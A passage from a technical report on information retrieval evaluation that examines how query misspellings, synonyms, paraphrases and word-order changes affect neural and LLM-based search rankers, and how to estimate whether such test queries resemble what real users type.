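The synonym results on TREC-DL-2019 changed much more.

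| Ranking model and query | nDCG@10 in the original | nDCG@10 in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original query | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| BERT, nearest word in a vector space | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| BERT, WordNet synonym | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| T5, original query | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| T5, nearest word in a vector space | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| T5, WordNet synonym | 0.55 | 0.71 |

In the reproduction, WordNet synonyms lowered BERT's score by 0.04 instead of 0.20 and did not lower T5's. Random variation in training can't explain this, because Hagen and colleagues used the same trained T5 model and the same queries. They note the discrepancy but don't identify its cause.

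Penha and colleagues report replacing each invalid variation with the original query before computing the scores in their table, so an invalid variation should count as no change. On TREC-DL-2019, 80 of the 172 paraphrases were invalid. The four paraphrasing rows still show an average loss of 0.10 across the seven models, which means the 92 valid paraphrases would have had to lose an average of 0.19 each. But the paper's text gives an average loss of 0.08 for paraphrasing, and the reproduced scores for BERT and T5, treated in the same way, also work out at about 0.08 per valid paraphrase. One possible explanation is that the synonym rows in the original table included variations the annotators had rejected. If so, a good part of the apparent weakness to synonyms came from queries whose meaning had changed.

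In the reproduction, BERT and T5 scored within 0.01 of the published values for all three misspelling generators on TREC-DL-2019. The conclusion that typos do more damage than rewording is therefore better supported than any estimate of the loss from synonyms, which relies on only 16 valid test queries from WordNet on this benchmark.

### Newer embedding models

Hagen and colleagues also tested five models that represent queries and documents as separate vectors. SBERT is a common BERT-based baseline. CharacterBERT builds each word's representation from its characters, and its developers trained it on queries with typos. AnglE is a BERT-based model that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard at the time. E5-Mistral is based on a seven-billion-parameter language model, and Ada v2 is a commercial model from OpenAI. Each model reranked 1,000 documents that BM25 had found with the original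 query, so the scores reflect only the model's sensitivity. The table gives nDCG@10 on TREC-DL-2019, averaged over the three misspelling generators and over the four paraphrasing generators.

| Model | Original | Misspelt | Stop words deleted | Two words swapped | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
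| E5-Mistral | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| AnglE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Ada v2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Misspellings lower the scores of SBERT and AnglE by about 20%, Ada v2 by 14%, and CharacterBERT and E5-Mistral by 9%. However, CharacterBERT scores lower than E5-Mistral on correctly spelt queries, so E5-Mistral still ranks results better for misspelt ones, even though it was not specifically designed to handle typos. Three of the other models do about as well as E5-Mistral on correctly spelt queries, so a test on those queries alone would not have distinguished them.

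The same study measured how far a change moves the query's vector. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is hard to compare between models because some models give all texts rather similar vectors. Hagen and colleagues therefore rescaled it:

$$\mathrm{adj}(v,v')=\frac{\cos(v,v')-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Here *μ* is the average similarity of two random texts under the model. If random texts have a similarity of 0.7, a query and its variation with a similarity of 0.85 get an adjusted value of 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. Misspellings and conversion to keywords moved the vectors most by this measure. Yet the table shows that deleting stop words hardly affected the ranking on TREC-DL-2019. If a query's vector moves but stays closer to the relevant documents than to the rest, the user sees the same results. The distance a vector moves is therefore a poor substitute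 for measuring the ranking itself.

### Language-model retrievers in 2026

Larger models have since become common in first-stage retrieval. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tests eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models, on four datasets with hundreds or thousands of queries each. Its generators mostly come from Penha and colleagues. For misspellings, the researchers used a broader set of character edits and changed one word of more than three letters per query. They repeated everything with five random seeds and reported the percentage drop in nDCG@10.

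The effect of misspellings varied most between models on MS MARCO. Contriever, a BERT-style model from 2022, lost about 42%, and the newer BGE-M3 lost about 17%. Three general-purpose retrievers built on language models, Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE, lost between 6% and 12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which are also built on language models but specialise in queries that require reasoning, lost roughly 27%, so size alone did not guarantee a small loss. On Natural Questions, a dataset of questions typed into Google, Contriever lost about 24%, and the other models were closer together.

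Synonyms remained a problem for every model. On MS MARCO, they reduced performance by 22% to 27%, and paraphrases reduced it by 13% to 20%. The researchers attribute this partly to query length. MS MARCO queries average six words, while on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, paraphrasing reduced performance by only about 3%.

But the procedure for generating these variations didn't include a human check that they kept the original meaning. It chose at random between the two synonym generators of Penha and colleagues, whose outputs were valid 62% and 36% of the time. One printed example is "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", where the original had "come out". If half of the synonym queries had lost the original meaning, an average loss of 25% could consist of a 10% loss on the valid half and a 40% loss on the rest. The apparent contrast with typos, which the newer models handle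 much better, may therefore be partly due to the generators.

Swapping two words in the query reversed the pattern. On Natural Questions, Contriever lost only about 3%, while several much larger models lost more. A possible reason is that most large language models process text from left to right, so each word's representation depends only on the words before it, whereas BERT-style models use the words on both sides. GTE, a language-model retriever modified to use both sides, was about as stable as the BERT-style models. To test the idea, the researchers modified a small Qwen3 model in the same way and retrained it on MS MARCO. The change helped only a little, and they regard the explanation as unverified.

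A second study, *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026), reached different results for some of the same models. It used BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions from Stack Exchange forums, programming problems and mathematics. It tested four retrievers with paraphrases, with one to three WordNet synonyms per query, with one or two unrelated words inserted, and with longer or shorter versions. It did not test misspellings. Where the paper reports nDCG@10, the table gives it on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over BRIGHT's 12 tasks.

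| Retriever | Original | Synonyms | Unrelated words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 17.9 | not stated | 16.9 |

The fourth retriever, BGE, kept 98 to 99% of its score throughout. GTE-Qwen2 is called GTE in the other study, where synonyms lowered its score on MS MARCO by at least 22%, but on BRIGHT its score rose by 5%. Query length again seems the most natural explanation for the difference. One synonym replaces a sixth of a six-word query, while BRIGHT's biology questions average 115 tokens (words or pieces of words), so even three synonyms replace less than 3% of the text. The 5% increase is small enough to be chance.

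Length cannot explain ReasonIR's result, however, because it lost 22% to synonyms on the same long queries. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that training on carefully structured reasoning queries may have left it sensitive to unexpected words, but they did not test this. Their results show that a model's robustness on one kind of query does not reliably carry over to another. GTE-Qwen2 and ReasonIR differed little on the MS MARCO synonym test but by a large margin on BRIGHT.

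Abdallah and colleagues call the insertion of unrelated words "adversarial", but they did not search for words that would harm the ranking. This report therefore classes the insertions as random variations and groups their result with the averages.

### Searching for the most harmful version

In an optimised query attack, the tester generates a set of candidates *C(q)* for each query, runs the ranking model on them and keeps the one with the largest loss:

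$$q^{*}=\arg\max_{q'\in C(q)}\bigl[M(q)-M(q')\bigr]$$

*M* is a measure of ranking quality such as nDCG@10. The aim is to find how badly the model can do on a query that still looks like the original. The tester needs to be able to run the model many times and, if the measure is nDCG@10, also needs the benchmark's relevance grades. An ordinary user has neither that access nor the grades. The search normally covers only some of the permitted changes, so it can miss a failure, and the damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst case.

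Even strict rules can permit many changes. The nine-letter word "Theraderm", for example, has around 500 versions that differ by a single edit: 8 from swapping neighbouring letters, 9 from deleting a letter, 225 from substituting one and about 250 from inserting one.

Wu and colleagues include a query attack among their five robustness tasks, making small edits to MS MARCO queries to lower the quality of the ranking. They permit four types of character edit and three types of word edit, and measure the rate at which a model's score drops. Their formula does not specify how to choose among these edits, so the same seven types could be used in a random test or an optimised attack.

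Wu and colleagues report that three neural models from before BERT (DSSM, Duet and Conv-KNRM) were robust to the query attack. DSSM may be robust because it represents a word by short overlapping sequences of letters. If those sequences are three letters long and include the word's boundaries, "equipment" has nine, and one wrong letter in the middle changes only three. BERT's tokenizer may instead split the misspelt word into entirely different pieces.

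A model can be robust in this sense and still return poor search results. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained and tested models on questions about people and computed the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. ColBERT scored 0.398, and DSSM, Duet and Conv-KNRM each scored below 0.25. If a model already misses the right document on the correctly spelt query, a typo cannot lower its score on that query. A drop rate therefore needs to appear next to the score on unchanged queries, because the weakest model may otherwise look the most robust.

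### Why the two kinds of number are not comparable

Suppose that each variation of a query makes the model fail with probability *f*, independently of the others. A random test with one variation per query then finds a failure rate of *f*. An attack that tries *k* variations succeeds if at least one of them fails, which has probability

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With *f* at 0.1 and 20 candidates, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. One study could report that a model fails on 10% of changed queries and another that an attacker can break 88% of queries, and both would be right about the same model. With 500 candidates, even an *f* of 0.01 gives a success rate above 99%. The attack's success rate depends on the number of candidates as much as on the model, so it means little unless that number is reported.

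Real failures are not independent, though, because some queries fail under almost any change and others under almost none. Each row of the following table shows an invented distribution of failures with the same average rate of 10% per variation.

| Distribution of failures | Share of queries where at least one of 20 variations fails |
|---|---|
| Each variation of every query fails independently with probability 0.1 | 0.88 |
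| Half the queries never fail; on the others, each variation fails with probability 0.2 | 0.49 |
| One query in ten fails on all 20 variations, the others on none | 0.10 |
| On every query, exactly two of the 20 variations fail | 1.00 |

In the second and third rows, failures cluster on particular queries. If one variation of a query fails, others probably will too, so further attempts add little. This positive correlation lowers the attack's success rate from 0.88 towards the random test's 0.10. The last row shows the opposite effect, which could arise if every query had one crucial word and only two of the candidates damaged it. A search would always find that word, which a random test would usually miss.

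An attack's success rate does not determine the average failure rate per candidate, which also depends on how many candidates cause failures on each query. If an attack tries 20 candidates per query and succeeds on 88% of queries, the average could range from 4.4%, if exactly one candidate causes a failure on each successfully attacked query, to 88%, if all 20 do.

Penha and colleagues ran no attack, but their experiment can show how selecting among query variations affects real rankings. For BERT on TREC-DL-2019, the original queries had an nDCG@10 of 0.645, while the variations from their ten generators averaged 0.50, or 0.54 in the reproduction. They also calculated the score if somebody always picked the best version of each query from the original and its ten variations. It was 0.72, even though no generator improved on the originals on average. Always picking the worst version would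 give at most 0.33, the average for queries with a random character substituted, because the worst version of a query can score no higher than that variation. The same model, queries and generators therefore yield a loss of about a fifth when the variations are averaged and about half or more when only the worst version counts.

Penha and colleagues also compared which variations hurt which models. On ANTIQUE, the losses from misspellings correlated at 0.80 between BERT and T5, and at 0.48 between BERT and BM25. If a search finds a misspelling that hurts BERT, it would probably hurt T5 too, so a tester doesn't need access to the exact model in use. The small losses from changes in word order were mostly specific to one model, with a correlation of only 0.16 between BERT and T5.

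A search for harmful versions of a query also tends to select invalid ones, which change the query's meaning. If 15 of 20 versions keep the meaning and fail with probability 0.1, while the other 5 change it and fail with probability 0.8, then on average 1.5 valid and 4 invalid versions fail. A failure picked at random is therefore invalid 73% of the time, although only 25% of the candidates are invalid. Missing relevance grades cause a similar problem. They may have little effect on an average over random variations, but a search that maximises the measured loss will favour any version whose results happen to be ungraded. Checking an optimised attack therefore requires someone to read the versions that the search selected and the documents they returned, not just a random sample of candidates.

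## Estimating the overlap between test inputs and real queries

Let *T* be the set of changed queries in a robustness test. The overlap is the probability that a query submitted to the search system belongs to *T* and makes the model fail:

$$O=\sum_{q\in T}p(q)\,F(q)$$

The test gives *F(q)*, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but the user query distribution *p(q)* must be estimated separately. Researchers can ask people whether a query looks real, search for it in a log, score it with a language model, train a classifier to tell test queries from real ones, or compare the test queries with what people wrote for the same need. Only a log gives a probability directly. Whatever the method, the overlap *O* can't exceed the average failure rate, because it leaves out failures on queries that weren't tested.

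### Human judgement

Validity checks are the most common form of human judgement. Penha and colleagues wanted to know whether users would type the variations their generators produced, but they checked only whether each variation kept the original query's meaning and fit the intended category of change. "How lengthy to seethe an ovum" arguably passes both checks, so a query can be valid even if nobody types it.

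Judging how natural test queries seem is a more direct way to estimate their overlap with real queries. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) describes MAPLE-Synth, which uses a language model to write search queries for scientific papers, with human queries as examples. Judges compared 150 of its queries with queries from other sources for naturalness, without knowing which was which. Most comparisons with human-written queries ended in a tie, as did most comparisons with machine-written queries that people had edited. MAPLE-Synth did much better than a language model without the examples.

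A tie means the judges saw no difference in realism, but one query could still be far more common than the other. "Ebay" accounted for about 0.4% of searches in the AOL log, and the name of a small local shop looks just as natural. The test could also miss small differences in realism because of its sample size. Even if all 150 comparisons had a winner, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in each direction.

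Judges also mistake real queries for machine output. "What is durable medical equipment consist of" is a real Bing query from the MS MARCO dataset, but an annotator who saw it among perturbed queries could easily reject it.

Replacing the judges with language models makes the problem worse. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) had three people judge where a searcher could have got the terms in queries: from the description of the need, common knowledge, personal experience or only by doing research. Language models given this kind of task agreed only weakly with the human annotators (a kappa between 0.21 and 0.37) but strongly with one another (0.79). Ma and colleagues attribute this to a shared bias, in which the models project their own knowledge onto the searcher. Agreement among language models is therefore poor evidence that a query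 is realistic.

Human judges are most useful for filtering out queries that have lost their meaning. They can roughly rank the remaining queries by plausibility, but they can't convert that ranking into values of *p(q)*.

### Matching against a log

With a log of *n* searches, the obvious estimate of *p(q)* is the number of times *q* occurs divided by *n*. Forty occurrences in ten million searches give four per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.9 to 5.4. Many perturbed queries will have no match at all, and then the log can only supply an upper limit. If a query has probability *p*, it is absent from *n* independent searches with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

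$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A query without a match in ten million searches could still have a probability of three in ten million. A search engine with a billion searches a day would then receive it about 300 times daily.

The same limit applies to a whole set of queries, provided the researcher chose the set before looking at the log. If none of the 500 or so one-edit versions of "Theraderm" occurs in the log, their combined probability is at most about 3/*n*. Adding up separate limits for each query would give 1,500/*n*, which is correct but needlessly loose.

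Exact matching treats "Theraderm uses" and "theraderm uses" as different queries, so researchers usually normalise both the test inputs and the real queries first. They might convert them to lower case, trim word endings, delete stop words or sort the words alphabetically. Each of these steps can erase the change being tested. After sorting, "medical is durable what equipment consist of" matches the original benchmark query, so the scrambled version appears to be as common as the grammatical one. Spelling correction can likewise erase typos. It is sensible to normalise only the features that the perturbation doesn't change.

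The upper limit of 3/*n* assumes that the log is a random sample of the searches of interest. Microsoft's ORCAS and MS MARCO Web Search are not random samples because Microsoft left out rarely submitted queries. A query may be missing only because it fell below the privacy threshold, so 3/*n* is not a valid upper limit for these logs. Until recently, test inputs could not be matched against queries written by AI agents (programs that search on a person's behalf). *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports that no logs of these queries existed and proposes a method for building such logs.

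A researcher also needs to know how much of the traffic a log misses. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard tool for this, uses the number of distinct queries that occur exactly once, *N₁*:

$$\hat U=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

If 300 queries occur once in a log of 1,000 searches, the next search has roughly a 30% chance of being new. This is because a query seen once was new when it arrived, and would be missing from the log without that one search. In terms of the earlier formula for unseen queries, the expected value of *N₁*/*n* is exactly *U* for a log with one fewer search.

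The calculation also works within a single information need. UQV100 has on average about 108 submissions and 58 distinct queries per topic. In a topic with these numbers, between 8 and 57 of the queries could have occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next person would write something new could be from 7% to 53%. The Beef Stroganoff topic has 19 distinct queries from 108 people. At most 18 of them can have occurred only once, so the estimate is at most 17%. The number of distinct queries alone is not enough for a precise estimate, so researchers who publish query collections should also publish how often each query occurred.

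Good-Turing doesn't identify the unseen queries. It also assumes that the distribution stays the same, so an old log will understate the share of new queries wherever news, products and names keep changing. The two estimates can be consistent even when they seem to conflict, because each unseen query may be extremely rare while all of them together make up 15% of searches, the figure Google reports.

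### Language-model likelihood

A language model can give a probability to a query that no log contains. It reads the query from left to right, assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and multiplies them. Since every extra token makes the product smaller, researchers often use perplexity instead, which corrects for the number of tokens *m*:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q)=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Bigr)^{-1/m}$$

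Low perplexity means that the text is predictable, or fluent. Perplexity and total probability can rank two queries differently. For example, a keyword query might have three tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a question might have ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The keyword query has a higher total probability (10⁻⁹ versus about 10⁻¹⁷), but the question looks far more natural because its perplexity is lower (50 versus 1,000).

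Neither number reliably estimates what people type if the model learned from ordinary prose, because perplexity then measures how much a query resembles a sentence. Almost 97% of the queries in White and colleagues' log were not phrased as questions. A model trained on articles and web pages will probably assign lower perplexity to "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease" than to "zinc wilson's disease", although people with the same need may well prefer the short version.

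Misspelled queries score even worse on perplexity. Hagen and colleagues note that BERT's tokenizer keeps "weird" as one piece but splits "wierd" into three. A few improbable pieces can dominate the average in a query of three or four words, though they would hardly matter in a paragraph. A perplexity filter may therefore remove queries with ordinary typos and keep "what is sustainable medical equipment", which is fluent but of doubtful validity.

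Text written by language models also tends to score as more fluent than human text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared passages, not queries, on MS MARCO and found that the average perplexity of the machine-written passages was 0.27 standard deviations lower. If perplexity were normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a random machine-written passage would be more fluent than a random human one about 58% of the time. The difference is modest, but it is in the opposite direction from what would be needed to recognise human queries by their higher fluency.

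Training the model on the log instead of prose would remove much of the mismatch. The model could learn that swapped letters are more common in some words than in others, and apply this to queries it has never seen. Its probabilities would still need checking on later searches, for instance by grouping queries by predicted probability and counting how often each group occurs. It would also have the same gaps as the log, including any rare queries removed by a privacy filter.

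### A classifier and its weights

Instead of modelling *p(q)* itself, a researcher can estimate how much more common a query is among real queries than among test queries. This requires a sample of each, with *n_real* and *n_test* examples, and a classifier that learns to tell them apart. Let *c(x)* be the classifier's probability that query *x* is real. If the classifier is well calibrated, Bayes' rule gives the density ratio

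$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{real}}}$$

The second factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. With 10,000 real queries and 2,000 test queries, a query with *c* = 0.9 gets a weight of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. A query with *c* = 0.5 gets a weight of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. According to the classifier, that query is equally likely to have come from either sample, but because the real sample is five times as large, the query is proportionally five times as common among test queries as among real ones.

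The weights turn the failure rate of the test into an estimate for real queries:

$$\hat F_{\text{real}}=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,F(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

A few heavily weighted queries can determine the whole result. The effective sample size shows how serious this is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose that ten of 2,430 test queries have a weight of 100 each and the rest have a weight of 0.1 each. The effective sample size is then about 15, so an estimated failure rate of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 25 percentage points.

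Extreme weights also depend on tiny differences in the classifier's output. Moving *c* from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight by ten, and few classifiers are calibrated well enough to distinguish the two values reliably. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable, but biases it towards the original test.

The classifier may also pick up differences unrelated to perturbation. If the real queries are sampled from all web searches and the test queries come from MS MARCO, words like "youtube" or "login" will be strong evidence that a query is real, and the classifier will assign weights largely by topic. To avoid this, the real and test queries should cover the same information needs. All versions of a query should also go in the same split, either training or evaluation, because otherwise the classifier may just memorize the topic.

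Weighting can't make up for kinds of queries that are missing from the test, even with a perfect classifier. If a generator makes only typos, its weighted output gives no information about unusual paraphrases. The average of *w* over the test queries, before any rescaling, is a partial check because it estimates the share of real queries that are of kinds the generator can produce. An average near 1 suggests that the generator covers almost all real queries. An average of 0.3 suggests that about 70% of real queries are of kinds the generator never produces, so the weighted failure rate applies only to the other 30%. This average is also unreliable when the effective sample size is small.

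### Comparing generated queries with human ones

If people have written queries for the same needs that a generator worked from, researchers can compare the two collections in both directions. Let *G* be the set of distinct generated queries for one need, *H* the set of distinct human queries, and *n_q* the number of people, out of *n*, who wrote *q*:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap H|}{|G|},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q\in G}n_q$$

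Precision is the share of generated queries that people actually wrote, and coverage is the share of people whose query the generator produced. For example, if a generator produces 20 queries, people wrote five of them, and 54 of 108 people used one of those five, then precision is 25% and coverage is 50%. Either measure alone is uninformative, because a generator can reach 100% precision by returning only the most popular query, and a program that prints every possible string has full coverage but almost no precision.

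Strict validity rules can lower coverage of real queries. Penha and colleagues left out changes of scope and aspect, which accounted for 43% of their labels for human queries. Leaving them out makes sense in an experiment that must keep a query's meaning fixed, but the experiment then misses much of the variety in the queries people type for the same need.

The human sample is also incomplete. Almost 3% of people with a given need could still write a query that none of the 108 people sampled wrote, by the 3/*n* rule. Measured precision is therefore usually an underestimate. A second group of people is a good benchmark for coverage. If their queries would match only half of the first group's, a generator that reaches 45% is doing well.

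Exact matches are rare, so most studies compare something else, such as shared words or the documents that the queries retrieve. Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026), in *Validating Search Query Simulations*, reviewed 24 papers and found two broad approaches. Some researchers test whether simulated queries can be told apart from real ones, while others test whether the two kinds of query lead to similar search results or the same ranking of systems. Kruff and colleagues then calculated the usual measures on four datasets. Standard quality scores such as nDCG and precision correlated with one another at 0.77 on average, so reporting several of them adds little. Measures of similarity between the queries themselves correlated at only 0.41 with measures of overlap between their results, so a good score on one kind is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

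In *Validating Simulations of User Query Variants*, Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer (2022) tried to reproduce queries that eight people had written, up to ten each for 50 topics from a TREC collection of newspaper articles. They used programs that chose words by rule. Some programs used only the topic description, as a searcher who had read it might. Others took typical words from the relevant documents, as if the searcher already knew those documents. A newer method combined words from the description with up to four from the relevant documents and scored the possible combinations.

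Averaged over all the queries each person wrote, nDCG over 1,000 results ranged from 0.379 to 0.498. Simple programs that used only the description reached at most 0.350, and the best simple program that used the relevant documents reached 0.594. Three versions of the newer method scored between 0.378 and 0.479, almost the same range as the people. Over 50 topics, the test found no evidence of a difference between one of these versions and one of the eight users (p = 0.99), which is weaker than showing that the two are equal.

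Yet the simulated queries shared few words with the human ones, so a program can match people's average results without producing the same queries. This may be good enough for comparing search systems, and the newer method did rank systems much as one person's queries did, at least for the first five queries per topic. Neither result supports using the simulated queries as a sample from *p(q)*. The method also used the relevant documents to choose some of its words, and a real searcher hasn't found those documents yet.

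Language models have a less visible version of this advantage because they may have learned about the topic in training. In an early experiment, *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* had GPT-3.5 write queries from the UQV100 backstories. The model didn't reproduce the full variety of human queries, but the two sets of queries retrieved relevant documents that overlapped by up to 71.1% when the researchers pooled the first 100 results per query. That percentage compares documents rather than queries, so it measures neither precision nor coverage as defined above.

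Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with eight newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models wrote 77,004 queries for UQV100's 100 topics under five sets of instructions. The backstory for one topic describes a friend worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", whereas a model wrote about prion disease and classic and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, terms that a searcher might learn from the search results.

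Ma and colleagues found such terms automatically by looking for words and phrases that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the backstory and every human query for the topic. After they removed generic words, 7.4% of the remaining terms in the machine-written queries met this description, and such terms appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The next table uses BM25 rankings and leaves out two sets of instructions that deliberately included material from relevant documents. "Judged" is the share of the first ten results that have a relevance grade, and bpref is a quality score that ignores ungraded documents.

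| Source of the queries | Queries with a flagged term | Judged | nDCG@10 | bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | none, by definition | 91% | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Models told to avoid unsupported terms | 20.7% | 74% | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Models without special instructions | 33.5% | 59% | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Models told to act as experts | 41.5% | 47% | 0.140 | 0.214 |

The machine-written queries scored lower than the human ones on nDCG@10 but higher on bpref. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models' queries find relevant documents that nobody has graded. With a cross-encoder as reranker, however, the human queries scored higher on bpref too, at 0.209 compared with 0.140 to 0.187. The existing grades are therefore not enough to determine which queries work better. Penha and colleagues didn't have this problem with their mostly rule-based variations, which slightly increased the number of judged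 documents. A robustness test that uses language models to rewrite queries needs new relevance grades before anyone can interpret a drop in nDCG@10.

A term's absence from the human queries doesn't prove that no searcher would use it. With about 108 submissions per topic, a term that 2 or 3% of people use could easily be missing, and a check of thousands of terms will find many such cases. Annotators examined 220 flagged terms and decided that 45.5% would require research. Ma and colleagues classify another 45% as terms that people may know but wouldn't naturally put in a query, and the remaining 9.5% as wrongly flagged, since the backstory did support them. The 7.4% figure is therefore best read as a rate of suspicious terms.

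Removing flagged terms from the queries that contain them lowered nDCG@10 by 0.066 on average, significantly more than removing the same number of other content words. A ranking model could therefore look more robust on machine-written variations than on human ones only because the machine has put words from the answer into the query. But the density of flagged terms explained less than 2% of the variation in nDCG@10 across queries, so filtering these terms out wouldn't make the results match those of human queries.

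Instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Generating many candidates and keeping those without flagged terms eliminated 99% of the detected cases, but choosing which terms to flag requires human queries on the same topic, so this filter can't replace collecting them where none exist. MAPLE-Synth instead shows the model examples of human queries, which may need less data. According to *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, language models without such examples wrote queries that were too specific and too formal. This agrees with what Ma and colleagues found in a quite different kind of search.

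### Reweighting a published result

Whole categories of change can still be weighted when individual queries have no usable weights. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any search engine. It averages, within each category, the losses in nDCG@10 that Hagen and colleagues reported for BERT on TREC-DL-2019 in their reproduction. The weights for the last three categories come from Penha and colleagues' labels for UQV100: 118 for changes between questions and keywords, 37 for word order and 215 for paraphrasing.

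| Category | Mean loss | Ten generators weighted equally | UQV100 shares, no misspellings | With 10% misspellings | With 26% misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.28 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 26% |
| Question to keywords | 0.065 | 20% | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| Word order | 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.053 | 40% | 58% | 52% | 43% |
| **Weighted loss** | | **0.119** | **0.052** | **0.075** | **0.111** |

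BERT scores 0.66 on the original queries, so the weighted loss ranges from 8% to 18% of its score. All four columns use the same model, queries and measured losses, and only the weights differ. The first column weights every generator equally, so the weight of each type of variation depends only on how many generators Penha and colleagues built for it: three for misspellings, two for keywords, one for word order and four for paraphrasing.

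If *m* is the share of misspelt queries, the last three columns follow from

$$L(m)=0.28\,m+0.052\,(1-m)$$

Every additional percentage point of misspellings raises the loss by about 0.0023. At 26%, misspellings account for roughly two thirds of the total loss. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the misspelling rate *m*, which can't be measured from UQV100 because its queries have been spelling-corrected. The 10% rate is close to Google's figure for web search, and the 26% rate comes from a single university's website. A spelling corrector would also reduce the loss. If users misspell 10% of queries and the corrector repairs four fifths of those, only 2% reach the ranking model with an error, and the loss falls to 0.057.

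The losses are uncertain too, because the reproduced scores probably also count each invalid variation as a loss of zero. Dividing by the number of valid variations instead raises the mean loss to about 0.08 for keywords and 0.10 for paraphrases, and raises the result without misspellings from 0.052 to about 0.083. That correction is larger than the effect of adding 10% misspellings. The loss of 0.28 for misspellings comes from random typos, which may do more or less harm than the errors people make. Pairs mined from a shopping log could be used to check this.

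The calculation also assumes that every query differs from the benchmark's wording in exactly one way. In practice, some people type the exact benchmark query and see no loss, and others combine a paraphrase with a typo. If half of all users typed the original wording, the average loss would be half of each figure in the table.

A further difficulty lies in the UQV100 shares, which describe differences between two people's queries. Suppose that a fraction *r* of people with some need type a question and the rest type keywords. Two people chosen at random then differ in this respect with probability

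$$2r(1-r)$$

This equals 18% whether *r* is 0.1 or 0.9. Changes between questions and keywords made up about 18% of Penha and colleagues' labels, so the labels fit a population that mostly types keywords as well as one that mostly asks questions. For a benchmark whose original query is a question, nine in ten users would type keywords instead if *r* is 0.1, and the average loss from keyword queries would be about 0.06. If *r* is 0.9, one in ten would, and the average loss would be about 0.007. Labelled pairs cannot show which value is right, however many are collected, but counting how many people wrote a question for each topic would give *r* directly.

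## Failures found in users' own queries

A robustness test can also use queries that people have already typed, which removes any doubt about whether users would submit them. Calculating the overlap between failures and user queries still requires knowing how often people submit each query and whether the model fails on it. Studies of real queries often lack at least one of these.

### Rewordings in a shop's search log

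Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robustness Analysis of E-Commerce Ranking System*, argue that earlier work on adversarial examples never established how manipulated queries relate to real ones. They add that it tested models in isolation, whereas a commercial search system may complete or rewrite a query before ranking results. They therefore measured the live rankings of a large online shop. They don't name the shop, but five of the six authors work at Amazon.

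Their program split each logged query into words, filtered them, trimmed the word endings and ignored word order. It paired queries that had the same remaining words, such as "battery AA" and "AA battery", which produced over 26 million pairs. A second set of more than 4 million pairs came from the shop's model for predicting which queries are similar, but most of the analysis uses the word-matched pairs because their meanings are closer.

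The researchers kept only English queries from the United States and compared the first 20 products for each. Every week they dropped the least-searched 20% of query-product combinations, and they kept at most the three most popular wordings of each query.

They had no relevance grades, so they couldn't compute nDCG@10. Instead they defined robustness as consistency, meaning that two queries with the same meaning should return the same list. Their Ranking Distance Score adds up a contribution from every product *r* that appears in either list:

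$$D(r)=\begin{cases}\left|\dfrac{1}{\log_2(p_1+1)}-\dfrac{1}{\log_2(p_2+1)}\right| & \text{if both lists contain } r\\[2ex]\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\log_2(m+1)}\right)+\dfrac{1}{\log_2(p+1)} & \text{if only one list contains } r\end{cases}$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the product's positions in the two lists. If only one list contains the product, *p* is its position there and *m* is the last position in that list. The logarithms are the same as in nDCG, so changes near the top count for more. The following example compares the list A, B, C, D with the list A, B, E, F.

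| Product | Position in first list | Position in second list | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |
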